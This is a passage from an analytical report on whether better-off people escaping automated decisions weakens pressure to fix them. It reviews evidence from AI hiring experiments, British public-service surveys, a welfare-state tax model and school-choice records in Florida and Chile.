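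So the premise holds in hiring, but weakly, and an approach from a recruiter is an imperfect sign that someone avoided the software. Black and colleagues' respondents said that a recruiter had invited them to apply, but their applications may then have gone through the same filter as everybody else's. The recruiter may also have used software to find them. From job advertisements posted between 2012 and 2018, Black and colleagues found that firms nearly tripled the rate at which they sought recruiters skilled in searching databases such as LinkedIn, relative to other workers. People who never turned up in those searches would not know they had been passed over. The survey covers only people who got a job, so it can't show whom the filters rejected.

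The gap is probably wider at the very top. *The Role of Headhunters in Wage Inequality* (Gorn, 2020) uses a model of the labour market to estimate that headhunters account for 32% of the rise in the share of American wages going to the top tenth of earners between 1970 and 2010. Headhunters were placing executives long before résumé filters became common, so most of those executives were never subject to the filters and their absence removed no complaints. The people whose exit could matter are mid-level professionals who would otherwise have applied through employers' websites.

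In some workplaces, automation affects quite senior staff. Lévesque describes remote workers whose employers track their keystrokes and eye movements, and includes among those who can't escape a lawyer on the way to partnership who is monitored by the firm's productivity software. Lévesque expects this monitoring to stop short of chief executives, whose performance boards judge by vaguer qualities such as leadership. If that is right, the people who escape it are well above the middle class.

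### When the human decision is worse

A person who pays for a human decision may get a worse one than an automated system would have made. Lévesque acknowledges that automated systems may be fairer or more accurate than the human processes they replace, and recent hiring experiments provide some support for this.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on automated hiring, describes the largest of these experiments. A firm received 70,884 job applications, and researchers randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made the final decision in every case. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports that applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer than those interviewed by humans. They were also more likely to start the job and stay in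 it, and were no less productive. The AI's interviews were more consistent and drew out more job-relevant information.

eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that applicants found the AI interviewer's voice less natural, about 7% of AI interviews had technical glitches, and recruiters took about twice as long to review the notes. Even so, nearly four in five applicants who could choose between a human and the AI picked the AI, possibly because it was easier to schedule. Their choice is the reverse of this report's premise that people who can avoid automation do so.

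*Better Together* (Aka and Palikot, 2025) reports two smaller experiments in which recruiters drew up shortlists from résumés alone or from résumés plus a report on an AI interview. The shortlisted candidates then met a human interviewer who did not know which method had been used. The pass rate for candidates shortlisted with the AI report was 17.5 percentage points higher in one experiment and 20 points higher in the other. The standard errors were 8.5 and 11.8 points, so the first result is barely significant at the usual 5 percent level and the second is not significant.

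The AI report helped most with junior candidates, whose résumés contain little and who are the least likely to hear from a headhunter. Aka and Palikot measured the probability that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen successful candidate above an unsuccessful one, which would be 0.5 for random guessing. Adding the AI report raised that probability by 0.18 for junior candidates and 0.08 for the rest.

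In a study by Aka and Palikot, three-quarters of the people invited to an AI interview never completed it. Completing it had more to do with how keen people were to find a job than with how well they would probably have done. If so, the employer loses people who have less need of a new job, but the remaining applicants are not noticeably worse, so it has no reason to reconsider using the software. That would count against the argument that employers will drop bad software because their best applicants refuse to use it. Fortune (2026) reported a survey by the hiring-software company Greenhouse in which four in ten candidates had abandoned a hiring round that required an AI interview. The published figures don't separate rich candidates from poor ones.

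Human gatekeepers can be as rigid as automated filters. In *Brokered Careers*, Bidwell, Choi and Fernandez-Mateo studied 1,342 job moves by 816 business school graduates. Graduates who moved through a search firm were less likely to change industry or type of work, and the study found no evidence that they fitted their new jobs better. In Gorn's model, by contrast, much of the headhunters' effect comes from better matching. The survey of actual moves seems to me the better evidence, although it covers a narrow group.

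Software may also be wrong in the elite's favour. According to *Algorithmic Inheritance* (2025), AI models favour people with elite surnames when they recommend candidates for jobs, loans and leadership positions. One objection is that people from rich families have often had a better education, so the surname carries real information about the applicant. Either way, an applicant with such a surname has little reason to avoid the software and even less to complain about it. If many systems work like this, keeping elites in them would add very little pressure to fix them.

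### AI that the better-off choose

The better-off also seem to use more AI by choice. The law paper *Private Again* (2026) describes unequal access to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, as a new layer of the digital divide. It cites work by Lijia Ma and colleagues, who argue that whether people adopt AI and how much they get out of it depend on education and technical background. It also cites research on how much computing power these agents use, which is one reason good ones may remain expensive. It proposes free or subsidised agents, a remedy for the poor having too little AI rather than too much.

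Luxury companies also sell the human touch. The Nation recounts that Hermès redesigned its website around an artist's hand-drawn illustrations, and that Gucci's customers mocked it for using AI in advertisements. But these examples concern taste and advertising, and a customer who admires hand-drawn illustrations may be content for software to approve the credit card payment.

In a newer paper, Lévesque tries to explain why elites both use AI and keep their distance from it. According to a summary by the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research centre on the internet, elites can resist handing their thinking over to AI, while entry-level workers feel compelled to do so and stop developing professionally. This is compatible with educated people using AI more, since a senior partner may use it every day and still decide when to overrule it. But the argument is about control over one's own work,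 so it relates only indirectly to who gets a human decision from an institution.

Wider use of language models among the better-off could help the people they leave behind. A lawyer who uses a language model at work will learn that such models sometimes produce made-up information, and may be quicker to doubt an agency that relies on one. But this experience would not teach the lawyer about a fault like the double counting in Universal Credit.

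### Where the evidence is still anecdote

The Nation cites a count by the nonprofit TechTonic Justice in which all 92 million low-income people in the United States have some basic part of their lives decided by AI. The count includes the 73 million people on Medicaid, since every state now uses AI to determine eligibility. But it covers only poor people, so it can't show a gap between them and the rich. Software also screens rich people's card payments for fraud, and if a count included this, nearly all of them would probably have something decided by AI too. The two groups may differ in how much is at stake in these decisions, which is harder to measure.

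Lévesque claims that private therapy keeps richer families out of child-welfare risk scores, but the evidence is one parent's account in a magazine. The claim is plausible, and if it is true, the people outside the system include much of the middle class, a far larger group than the people on Meta's list. Testing it would require matching private insurers' records with child-welfare files. Families also fared unequally when people made the decisions. A 2017 study that Lévesque cites found that authorities investigate 53% of Black children for possible maltreatment at some point in childhood, compared with 28% of white children.

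Lévesque and The Nation both claim that rich customers reach a person in customer service while everyone else gets an automated menu, but neither provides a figure. Waiting times by type of account would settle the question. Lévesque also lists mortgages among the decisions that analog privilege covers but gives no data on them, and *Algorithmic Inheritance* tests how models treat surnames rather than following a bank's customers. It would be useful to compare, across income levels, how many loan applications software rejects without a person looking and how many of those applicants then get a person to look again, and banks presumably have both numbers.

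## Surveys and experiments on who leaves and who complains

The exit of influential people from a faulty system matters only if they would have complained about it. The invented complaint table assumed that they contest 40% of the errors made against them and everyone else 5%, and most of the result depends on that guess. Nobody can observe what people who left would have done had they stayed, so researchers have asked users of public services what they complain about and whether they could afford to go elsewhere, or have described a failing service to volunteers and varied the options for leaving it. Most of this work is about schools, doctors and councils. Only one of the studies below, on job applicants, deals with software.

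The most thorough British survey is by the political scientists Keith Dowding and Peter John. *The Three Exit, Three Voice and Loyalty Framework* (Dowding and John, 2008) analysed its first round, in which 4,067 of the 9,500 people sampled from the polling company YouGov's panel replied. Dowding and John thought Hirschman's exit and voice were too coarse for public services, so they split each into three. People can exit by moving house, paying a private provider or switching to another public one. They can use voice by complaining on their own behalf, voting or acting with others.

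The split is useful because different exits remove different kinds of pressure. A family that moves to another town stops voting and complaining in the old one, but a family that stays and pays for a private school still votes for the local council and depends on it to empty the bins.

### Whether richer people complain more

Dowding and John expected educated and well-off people to find it easier to write to an official or join a campaign, but also easier to leave. These people tend to be less satisfied with public services too, probably because they expect more.

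In the survey, income had very little to do with taking part in public life. Dowding and John counted how many of four things each person had done: gone to a public meeting or rally, joined a demonstration, signed a petition, or met neighbours to complain or lobby. The correlation between this count and personal income was 0.06, so income accounted for less than half of one percent of the variation in the count. Once they allowed for age, sex, race and education, they could not distinguish the effect of household income from zero. Education still mattered, and richer people were more likely to vote.

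Local ties mattered far more. A score for ties such as membership of clubs, unions and churches had a correlation of 0.40 with taking part and 0.24 with complaining. Some of this is circular, since people often sign petitions and attend meetings through the groups they belong to. But if local ties do more than money to make people put pressure on a council, private purchase removes fewer of those people than the loss-of-pressure claim implies. The elite in that claim includes people with useful connections, who may not be rich enough to leave.

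In their model of individual complaints to a provider, such as a letter about a broken street light, Dowding and John left out income and used people's circumstances instead. Council tenants were more likely than others to have complained, and people in full-time work were slightly less likely. Dowding and John had expected this because people of higher status, though they may be better at complaining, use fewer public services, and the ones they use tend to have fewer problems.

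This seems to count against the idea that elites supply most of the complaints, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the survey counted complaints per person and the claim depends on complaints per error. Suppose a council tenant experiences ten errors in a year and complains about two, while a homeowner experiences one and complains about it. The tenant has complained twice as often, but the homeowner is five times as likely to contest any given error. To find out whose exit would be the greater loss to an institution, researchers would have to count errors as well as complaints.

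### Users who can't afford to leave

Hirschman expected people with no way out to complain more. To test this, Dowding and John needed to identify people who wanted to leave and couldn't. They put the cost of a private school at £10,000 a year and asked parents using state schools whether they would go private if their income rose by £20,000. Of the 1,929 people in this comparison, 651 said they would, and Dowding and John called them "locked in". For health, they asked how likely people were to buy private insurance if their salary rose by £1,000. People can answer hypothetical questions like these wishfully, but a year later the parents who had said yes were more inclined towards private schools than those who had said no.

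Dowding and John concluded that locked-in users complain more, but the evidence in their article is mixed. In simple comparisons, people locked in to state schools complained somewhat more, though the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and there was little sign of the same pattern in health. When Dowding and John controlled for age, sex, tenancy, work and satisfaction with the council, lock-in to state schools no longer predicted complaints, but lock-in to the National Health Service did.

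The health effect is also small. Each step up the five-point scale, from "very unlikely" to buy insurance up to "very likely", raised the chance of having complained by at most 1.8 percentage points, so people at the top of the scale were at most about 7 points more likely to have complained than people at the bottom. A one-point difference in satisfaction with the council had more than five times the effect of one step on the lock-in scale.

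A more basic problem with the comparison is that locked-in people may complain more just because they are unhappier. Someone who would go private if they had the money is presumably less happy with the public service than someone who would stay anyway. The controls only partly deal with this because they measure satisfaction with the council, not with the hospital or the school. To support the claim, a study would have to compare unhappy people who couldn't leave with equally unhappy people who did.

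Dowding and John found that people who were less satisfied with local schools, or less confident of getting timely NHS treatment, were more likely to have gone private, which fits the idea that alert users leave first. But the correlations are about 0.03 to 0.06, as small as the one between income and taking part. In the models with controls, people who had gone private complained about public services no more or less than other people.

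That last result could mean that private customers have always complained about as much as other people. It could also mean that they used to complain more than average and dropped to the average after leaving. A single survey round cannot distinguish between these explanations. The complaints also cover everything from rubbish collection to housing, so a patient with private insurance who has stopped complaining about hospitals could still be writing to the council about potholes.

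The clearest sign of alert people leaving came from those who planned to move house. Among those who expected to move to another council's area, 5.9% had done at least three of the four public activities, compared with 3.3% of those who expected to move within the same area. They also complained a little more. But about 63% of people who thought a move very likely had voted in local elections, compared with 81% of those who thought it very unlikely. Age explains part of that gap, since young people move more and vote less, but some of it remained after Dowding and John allowed for age. They suggest that people see no point in putting effort into a place they will soon leave.

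### What the later rounds added

Dowding and John repeated the survey with the same people for five years. In *Voice and choice in health care in England* (2011), they found that people unhappy with the NHS were more likely both to complain and to plan to use private care. Those who could not go private were likely to complain. So the same person might well do one and then the other.

The fullest account is their book, *Exits, Voices and Social Investment* (2012), which found that people who got no reply to a complaint were less satisfied and more likely to leave. If people usually complain and are ignored before they leave, an institution has often already heard from its best critics. Their departure then removes only their future complaints, which it might also have ignored.

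Automated decisions may not follow this order, because people often avoid them before anything has gone wrong. A professional whom a recruiter invites to an interview may never have gone through the résumé filter, and so has nothing to complain about. By contrast, the school and hospital users in the survey had usually tried the public service and could say what was wrong with it.

Simmons, in *Book Review* (2012), praised the book for separating the three kinds of exit and of voice, and thought the new data strongly supported doing so, though he noted that some of its conclusions rest on rather small differences. He also objected that all three exits involve switching to something else, while some people withdraw and get no service. These people are easy to miss in a study of choice. They could be numerous in the automated systems that matter most here, as the taxpayers who never answered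 the IRS's letters suggest, and they are unlikely to be rich.

### A doctors' practice that gets worse

Surveys compare people who differ in many ways besides their ability to leave. James and John (2021), in *Testing Hirschman's exit, voice, and loyalty model*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning how many alternatives people had. In July 2018 they asked 1,528 UK adults to imagine that their doctors' practice, previously outstanding, had become much worse, and that an independent inspector had confirmed it. About a third read that they had no other practice to go to, a third that they could choose one other, and a third that they could choose four others. They then rated from 0 to 10 how far they would complain on their own and together with other patients.

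Hirschman's book supports two different predictions about how having alternatives affects complaining. Patients with no alternative should complain most if having nowhere to go makes people complain, while those with one alternative should complain most if complaints need a believable threat to leave. James and John wrote down both predictions before publishing and found no support for either. The number of practices made no detectable difference to complaining, alone or with others, or to how effective people thought a complaint would be. How long they had been with their real doctor didn't matter either.

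With about 500 people in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations, or roughly half a point on the scale if answers about complaining varied as much as answers about satisfaction. A large effect is unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a small one. Londoners seemed to react more to the choices than others did, possibly because they are used to having several practices nearby, but with so many comparisons this may be chance. James and John say they have not refuted Hirschman.

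The experiment is stronger evidence against one version of the loss-of-pressure claim than against the other. Dowding and John distinguish two ways in which exit might weaken voice. People who can always leave may never learn how to complain, or the people who are good at complaining may leave, so that those who remain do neither. The experiment's scenario took only a few minutes, so it couldn't test whether people lose the habit of complaining. It couldn't test the second effect either, because everyone in a group had the same options and nobody was left behind.

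The alternatives were also public practices, free to the patient, and the NHS pays practices partly by the number of patients on their lists. A patient who switches therefore pays nothing but costs the old practice money. The incentives are different for both sides when someone pays for a private service to escape an automated decision, particularly if the institution is a benefits department that saves money when people leave. James and John varied the number of practices but not the price, which is what separates elite exit from ordinary choice.

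A reply from the practice did make a difference. James and John split the sample again. Half read that the practice had admitted the decline and promised to improve, and the other half read that it had not responded. Those who read about a reply rated their satisfaction 3.30 points higher, a very large effect for a few sentences. Among people who had somewhere else to go, a reply also lowered the intention to leave by 1.13 points. Both effects were stronger among people who rarely switch providers of other services.

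James and John sensibly conclude that public services should answer people. Their result is less comforting for anyone who hopes that complaints will lead to repairs, because patients in the scenario reported being more satisfied when the practice had only promised to improve. An institution can therefore reduce some of the pressure on it by sending a good letter, and this would apply to influential complainers too if they had stayed. The effect presumably wears off if the promise is not kept, but the experiment ended too soon to tell.

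In one survey that James and John cite, 52% of people said they would consider registering with another practice near home, but in another, only 13.9% of patients who had changed practice gave dissatisfaction as a reason. Empel, Gravelle and Santos, in *Does quality affect choice of family physician?*, used records from 6,766 English practices to study patients who changed practice without changing address, reasoning that these patients probably know most about quality. Matching these departures with the complaints each practice received could show whether complaints fall after well-informed patients leave or had already peaked by then.

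### How people vote after leaving

People who leave a service can still put pressure on it at elections. In Dowding and John's survey, people who had moved to private providers were as likely to vote as anyone else, and they took part in public meetings and petitions just as much. This is evidence against the claim that exit reduces the pressure to fix a service, at least for schools and health care in Britain.

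American evidence on drinking water points the other way. Manuel Teodoro, Samantha Zuhlke and David Switzer's *The Profits of Distrust* (2022) treats buying bottled water as a form of exit from the public water supply. They found that people who drank bottled water participated less in politics than people who drank tap water. They describe a vicious circle in which bad service destroys trust in government, distrustful people pay for a commercial substitute and withdraw from politics, and the public service then faces less pressure to improve.

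The bottled-water study is the closest to direct evidence that leaving a service reduces the pressure to fix it, but the people in it are not elites. Bottled water is especially common among poorer, Black and Hispanic Americans, who pay far more for it than for tap water. It is also hard to tell whether buying bottled water makes people withdraw from politics or whether distrust of government causes both. If distrust causes both, taking away bottled water would not make them more likely to vote.

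People who leave may also vote for something different, so turnout is only part of the question. Busemeyer and Iversen (2020) model this in *The Welfare State with Private Alternatives*. In their model, a household pays a share t of its income in tax, spends a share p on buying a service privately, and spends the rest on other things. The tax pays for an equal amount of the service for everyone. The household cares about its other spending and the total amount of service it gets, with a weight a on the service. Each further pound of either is worth less to it than the one before.

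If y is the household's income and Y the average income, the household's welfare is

ln[(1 − t − p)y] + a × ln(py + tY)

Raising the tax rate a little reduces the first term and increases the second. The household's preferred rate, t*, is the one at which the loss and the gain are equal. Writing r for the household's income relative to the average (r = y/Y), this happens when

1 / (1 − t − p) = a / (pr + t)

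which rearranges to

t* = (a − p(a + r)) / (1 + a)

A household that values the service as much as its other spending (a = 1) and has no private option (p = 0) prefers a tax rate of 0.5, whatever its income. A rich household pays more tax for the same service, but it also values an extra pound less, and with these particular functions the two effects cancel. If a is still 1 but every household spends a tenth of its income privately (p = 0.1), a household on half the average income (r = 0.5) prefers a rate of (1 − 0.15)/2 = 0.425, and one on twice the average (r = 2) prefers (1 − 0.3)/2 = 0.35.

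So the private option lowers the tax that both households want, and lowers it further for the richer one, because a tenth of its income buys four times as much service. The gap would be wider if households could choose p as well. A rich household that spends one percent of its income on private care gets care worth that amount, whereas a one percent tax gives it public service worth only one percent of the average income. A household with above-average income that could choose both p and the tax rate would therefore want no public service. Busemeyer and Iversen likewise conclude that people who opt for the private alternative would prefer a tax rate of zero.

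They add that means-tested benefits are different because private insurers sell pensions and health cover, but nobody sells insurance against becoming poor. Better-off people should therefore still support a basic safety net, even when they would like to abolish public services that compete with what they buy. Where private alternatives exist, the rich should object most to benefits for everyone and least to benefits aimed at the poor. This contradicts an established view in political science that the well-off support a welfare state only if they get something from it.

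To test this, Busemeyer and Iversen used a 2006 international survey that asked people whether their government should spend more or less on different programmes. They compared pensions, which people can also buy privately, with unemployment benefit, which they mostly can't, in up to 20 rich countries. The pension results fit the model. In countries whose public pensions were not particularly aimed at the poor, about 66% of poorer people and 45% of richer people wanted higher spending. Where pensions favoured the poor, the figures were 69% and 62%. For unemployment benefit, the gap between poorer and richer people was instead larger where benefits were more targeted, at 20 points rather than 12.

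Pensions and unemployment differ in other ways, so they also compared countries with large and small private pension systems. The evidence here is weaker. In countries with more private pensions and untargeted public ones, the gap in support for more spending between poorer and richer people was 20 points, as the model predicts. But the gap was also 20 points in countries where the state paid for nearly all pensions, though the model predicts a small one. Support for more spending was about 13 points lower among both rich and poor where private pensions were common. When all the countries were analyzed together, the gap did narrow as the public share rose. Neither result deserves much trust, because each group had only eight or nine countries and the margins of error were large.

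Busemeyer and Iversen accept that a survey from a single year can't show what causes what. Countries where people like the state less may have allowed more private pensions. The other studies they review had conflicting results. Bendz found that Swedes who had used private alternatives became more favourable to further privatisation. Edlund, in Sweden, and Calzada and del Pino, in Spain, found little sign of such a spiral and found that public services remained popular.

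Even if the model is right, people who want to spend less on a service may still care whether it makes mistakes. A taxpayer who dislikes a benefit, for example, may be annoyed to learn that software is paying the wrong people. The model's prediction about safety nets implies that richer voters will keep paying for systems like Universal Credit, which is reassuring in one way. But they pay for it as they would for fire insurance, without having made a claim, and people rarely know how well an insurer treats claimants until they make a claim themselves.

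### Personal and shared remedies

The evidence so far concerns whether people leave or complain, but the loss-of-pressure claim also depends on whether they want the system fixed or would settle for a remedy of their own. The best evidence on this is a recent experiment on automated hiring. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather have judge them. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and which protections they offered.

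Because the features varied independently, Wang and colleagues could measure how much each one changed the chance that people would pick a system:

| Feature | Change in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections cut from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision | 27.2 |
| A human re-examines the case after a rejection | 15.6 |
| The applicant can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
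| A meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent audit for bias | 6.8 |

These applicants valued a human decision-maker about as much as a two-thirds cut in wrongful rejections, and the difference was not distinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues treat the right to a second look as voice and the right to ask for a human from the start as exit, and people valued voice slightly more.

These answers may not conflict with the large hiring experiment in which nearly four in five applicants chose an AI interviewer over a human one. Those applicants were choosing only who would ask the questions, and human recruiters made every final decision. People may not mind talking to software as long as a person decides. Another difference is that Wang and colleagues asked about imaginary systems, so respondents could easily say they preferred a human without having to wait for one.

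The most important finding for elite exit is that the protections did not become more attractive as the software got worse. The value of an appeal changed by a tenth of a percentage point between a system that wrongly rejects 10% of good candidates and one that wrongly rejects 30%. It should have risen if people valued an appeal only as a way to reverse mistakes. The value of asking for a human at the start changed by half a point and that of the audit by about one. All three changes were within the five points that Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to treat as negligible. The value of having a human decide was, if anything, slightly lower at the highest error rate, though that result depended on the statistical method.

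Applicants may value a human partly as a matter of respect, as older research on fair procedures suggests, or they may doubt that an appeal would work in a system that makes so many mistakes. Wang and colleagues could not separate these explanations. In either case, people may be paying for a human decision for reasons unrelated to the software's accuracy. If so, a rise in departures doesn't necessarily mean that an institution's error rate has gone up, and improving the software might not bring them back.

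The number of applications is also a poor measure of whether job seekers are content with AI in hiring. About 8% of the job seekers doubted that employers had the right to use it but still intended to apply to employers that did.

The audit ranked last, valued at a quarter as much as a human decision-maker. Because an audit is the only protection in the list that works on the whole system, this seems at first to support the suspicion that people care about their own way out and not about the system. Wang and colleagues explain the low value by saying that an audit offers rejected applicants no route they can use and that its benefits are spread over everybody.

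This reading calls for caution. The audit in the experiment looked for bias between groups, and people who don't expect bias against their own group have little to gain from that. More importantly, Wang and colleagues told people each system's error rate. People mainly want an audit because it might uncover errors and get them fixed, but here an audit could not change the stated rate. When people could choose fewer errors directly, which is a systemic correction, they valued it as highly as anything else on offer. They seem to care more about a system's accuracy than about the processes that produce it.

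Answers also depend on the role in which people are asked. Wang and colleagues asked which system people would prefer to be judged by, which invites them to think about themselves. Ipsos MORI's *What do people want, need and expect from public services* (2010) asked the broader question of what the government should put first in running public services, and the answers were more public-spirited. Half of the British public chose the common good, less than a third chose the amount of tax people pay, and a fifth chose the quality of service that individuals receive. Respondents give up nothing by answering this way, but the results suggest that the same person could want a way out of an automated system for themselves as an applicant and an audit of that system as a voter.

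People's responses to services they already use look more like the applicant's side. Dowding and John found that locked-in parents made more individual complaints, but that being locked in had no effect on voting. They took this as support for Hirschman, but added that people who are locked into a service "try to improve it for themselves". A complaint about one child's school place or one tenant's boiler is a request for an individual override, so if the people who left would have complained in the same way, those who stayed lost little from their leaving.

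None of these studies looked separately at the elites the claim is about. Wang and colleagues recruited job seekers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 35% of them were unemployed. They tested whether the preference for a human varied with age, sex or previous experience of AI evaluation, and found only that it was slightly stronger among women. They did not report results by income. Dowding and John's respondents did report their incomes, but a panel of about four thousand people would include very few who could get a minister or a chief executive on the phone. A survey can measure how often moderately well-off people write letters, but it provides almost no evidence on whether a call from someone with real influence gets a faulty system repaired or only gets that person's own case sorted out.

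## Records of schools after better-off families leave

Schools have the longest record of what happens to the people left behind, which surveys can't show. Families in many countries can pay for a private school or use public money to attend one, and governments test the pupils who stay in public schools. American voters also elect the local boards that run public schools, so election records give some idea of who still takes an interest in those schools after leaving them.

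### Who leaves, and why

When a school's results fall after its richer families leave, their leaving may not be the cause, because the same event can drive some families out and harm the children who stay. That probably happened in the Great Recession, when American school funding fell by an average of $651 a pupil, or 5.8%, between 2008 and 2013. Park (2026), in *Public Education Funding Cuts and Enrollment Shift to Private Schools*, used differences in the size of the cuts to estimate how many families left because of them. Some states had long relied more on state taxes to fund their schools, which drop sharply in a recession, and seven had no income tax to help them recover. Both conditions existed years before the recession, so they help to separate the effect of the cuts from the effect of the recession itself.

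Each $1,000 cut per pupil raised the share of children in private schools by 0.48 to 0.57 percentage points, from a base of about 10%. Private enrolment still fell overall, presumably because many families could no longer afford the fees, but it fell less where the cuts were deeper. Park calculates that the average cut moved about 182,000 pupils, or roughly four in every thousand children outside private schools.

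The richest tenth of households hardly reacted to the cuts, and neither did the poorest group. The families who moved came from the middle and upper middle. Park's likely explanation is that many rich families use private schools whatever happens and many poor ones never do. Many of the most influential parents were therefore outside the public schools before the cuts came, and any pressure they might have applied as public-school parents was already missing. The geographic pattern is less reliable than the income pattern. In an earlier draft, *Public School Funding and Private Schools in the United States* (2022), Park found the effect strongest among better-off pupils in disadvantaged areas, but the later version has it strongest in well-off areas.

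The pupils who stayed had fewer adults to teach them. A $1,000 cut in spending per pupil took $526 out of teaching budgets and reduced the number of teaching assistants per pupil by about 8%. Test scores and college entry also fell, according to a study by Jackson, Wigger and Xiong described in Education Next's *Test scores and college-going declined after Great Recession spending cuts*. The cuts probably caused both the departures and the falling scores, though someone who saw only those two could easily think one had caused the other.

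Something like the reverse happened in New York City, where pupils came back to public schools after funding rose. *Quantifying the Supply Response of Private Schools to Public Policies* (Dinerstein and Smith, 2016) explains that from the 2007–08 school year the city funded schools by a formula based on their pupils' characteristics, and about half of the schools gained, by an average of $450 a pupil. The final version of the study, summarised in the American Economic Association's *How public policy affects private schools* (2021), estimates that an extra $1,000 a pupil reduced the number of private schools nearby by 6%. Many private schools are so small that losing a few pupils in each year group closes them. About a fifth of the pupils whom the better-funded schools gained came because the private sector had shrunk, so some families returned because their school had closed, not because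 they had changed their minds.

In the 2016 draft, pupils who stayed in the better-funded schools throughout made about 2% of a standard deviation more progress in maths for every $1,000, and no measurable extra progress in English. The returning parents may have made some complaints, but the money alone could account for a gain that small, and Dinerstein and Smith did not measure complaints.

Families can also leave without a funding cut. In *School Enrollment Shifts Five Years After the Pandemic*, Francis and Goodman (2025) compared enrolment in Massachusetts with its trend before Covid-19. By autumn 2024 local public schools were 2% below trend, private schools 14% above it and home schooling 45% above it. The richest fifth of districts had lost a larger share of their pupils than other districts, and almost all the losses were in grades 5 to 8, where enrolment was down 8%. These departures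 are too recent for anyone to know much about their effect on the children still enrolled.

### Four effects that test scores mix together

When families leave a school, at least four things can change for the children who stay. Competition may make the school work harder to stop others leaving. The school may have more or less money per pupil. Its pupils have different classmates, who may help or hinder them. And the parents who left may stop complaining to the principal, joining the parents' association and voting in school elections. The loss-of-pressure claim is about this last change, the loss of voice, and evidence for the other three does not support it.

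A school's average score also falls when high scorers leave, even if the pupils who stay learn just as much as before. Suppose a school has 100 pupils, of whom 50 score 60 and 50 score 40, so the average is 50. If 30 of the high scorers leave for private schools, the average among the remaining 70 is (20 × 60 + 50 × 40) / 70, or about 45.7.

Researchers can avoid this problem in two ways, though each has a drawback. They can follow the same children over time, as they did in Florida, or average over every child in an area, including those who left, as they did in Chile.

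### Florida, where poorer families left

In 2002 Florida began a scholarship programme that lets low-income pupils attend private schools, funded by companies that get the full amount back in tax credits. It grew from 15,585 pupils to 108,098 in 2017–18, about 3.6% of the state's schoolchildren. Figlio, Hart and Karbownik (2023), in *Effects of Maturing Private School Choice Programs on Public School Students*, followed some 1.2 million public school children. They measured how much private-school competition each public school faced before the programme started, then tested whether children's results improved more in the competitive areas as the programme grew.

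By 2013–14, combined maths and reading scores had risen by about 14% of a standard deviation more in the competitive areas than elsewhere. Suspensions and absences also fell, and poorer pupils gained most. Figlio and colleagues report a gain of 5.1% of a standard deviation for each doubling of the programme. But their estimate is per unit of the logarithm of enrolment, so if they used natural logarithms, as economists usually do, the gain from a doubling is about 3.5%. Either gain would move a pupil in the middle of the state's scores past one or two in every hundred other pupils.

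Scores in the competitive areas were already pulling ahead in 2001–02, after the state announced the programme in spring 2001 but before the first pupils used it in 2002–03. Nobody had left yet, so the schools had the same pupils and parents and much the same money as before, but they now faced the prospect of losing pupils. Congress was also debating a national law to put pressure on weak schools, which might explain some of the early gain, since the schools facing the most competition tended to be weaker. Figlio and colleagues doubt it, because Florida already had a comparably strict law and because richer pupils gained as well.

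They then looked for other explanations of the later gains. They used birth certificates to predict how well each school's pupils would do from their background alone, and found that the remaining pupils were not easier to teach. Class sizes fell slightly, but not by enough to matter. They attributed the gains to competition after excluding the other explanations they could measure, but they had no data on what parents said to schools. Hirschman thought that an easy exit discourages people from complaining, but that a believable threat to leave can make their complaints more effective. Some of the effect they attribute to competition could therefore come from more effective complaints.

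None of this tests elite exit, because the programme admitted only poorer families. The income limit for a family of four was at first about $49,000 in 2021 dollars. The state later loosened it, but better-off parents still had no new reason to leave. Florida's public schools lost some of their poorest pupils and kept their influential parents, so their record is good evidence that schools respond to the threat of departures, but almost no evidence about what happens when the most influential parents leave.

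Some schools also got worse, which the averages do not show. As the programme grew, schools in competitive areas became more likely to earn an A from the state, by 2.4 percentage points for each unit of the logarithm, and also more likely to earn a D or an F, by 2.1 points. Since 49% of schools earned an A and 9% a D or an F, the second change is proportionally much larger. The grades depend on everybody who sat the tests, so a changing intake could explain the pattern. But it is also consistent with some schools trying to improve when they faced losing pupils and others going into the decline that Hirschman described.

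### Chile, where the middle class left

Chile comes closer to the claim. In 1981 its government began to pay private schools that charged no fees the same amount per pupil as public ones, and it tied each municipality's school budget to enrolment. More than a thousand new private schools opened, and the private share of enrolment rose from 20% to 40% by 1988. The expensive private schools, which taught 6 or 7% of children before the reform, mostly refused the payments and went on charging fees. So here, too, the richest families had left public schools before the reform, and the middle class left after it.

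*When Schools Compete, How Do They Compete?* (Hsieh and Urquiola, 2003) compared about 150 Chilean municipalities, some of which had seen much faster growth in private schooling than others. Average test scores rose no faster where private schooling had grown most, and more children there had to repeat a year. These averages include pupils who left for private schools, so moving pupils between schools does not by itself change them. The median Chilean pupil also did no better in 1999 than in 1970 relative to pupils from the twelve other countries that took the international tests in both years.

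Public schools, meanwhile, fell behind the average of their own municipality. Where the private share was one standard deviation higher, the relative maths score of public schools was about 40% of a standard deviation lower, and it dropped further over time where private schools grew faster. The drop could reflect harm to the children who stayed, from weaker classmates or the loss of complaints from families who left, but the invented school above would produce the same drop with no harm to anyone. Hsieh and Urquiola point out that it is even compatible with public schools teaching better than before.

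Their solution was to use the average for the whole municipality. That is a sensible way to judge whether vouchers raised attainment overall, but it doesn't show what happened to the pupils left behind. If a fifth of pupils moved and gained four points each while everyone else lost one, the average would not change. We therefore can't tell from this record whether Chile's public school pupils did worse because others left.

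In Chile, municipal officials closed very few public schools, and because the money went to the municipality, a school could lose pupils without automatically losing funds. The Nigerian railways were in a similar position, since their managers could lose customers without much financial trouble. Private schools responded to competition, but partly by choosing their pupils. Most used admissions tests or interviews with parents, and many of the new ones adopted uniforms and English names to resemble the elite schools. Hsieh and Urquiola suspect that parents encouraged this because they wanted good classmates for their children at least as much as good teaching.

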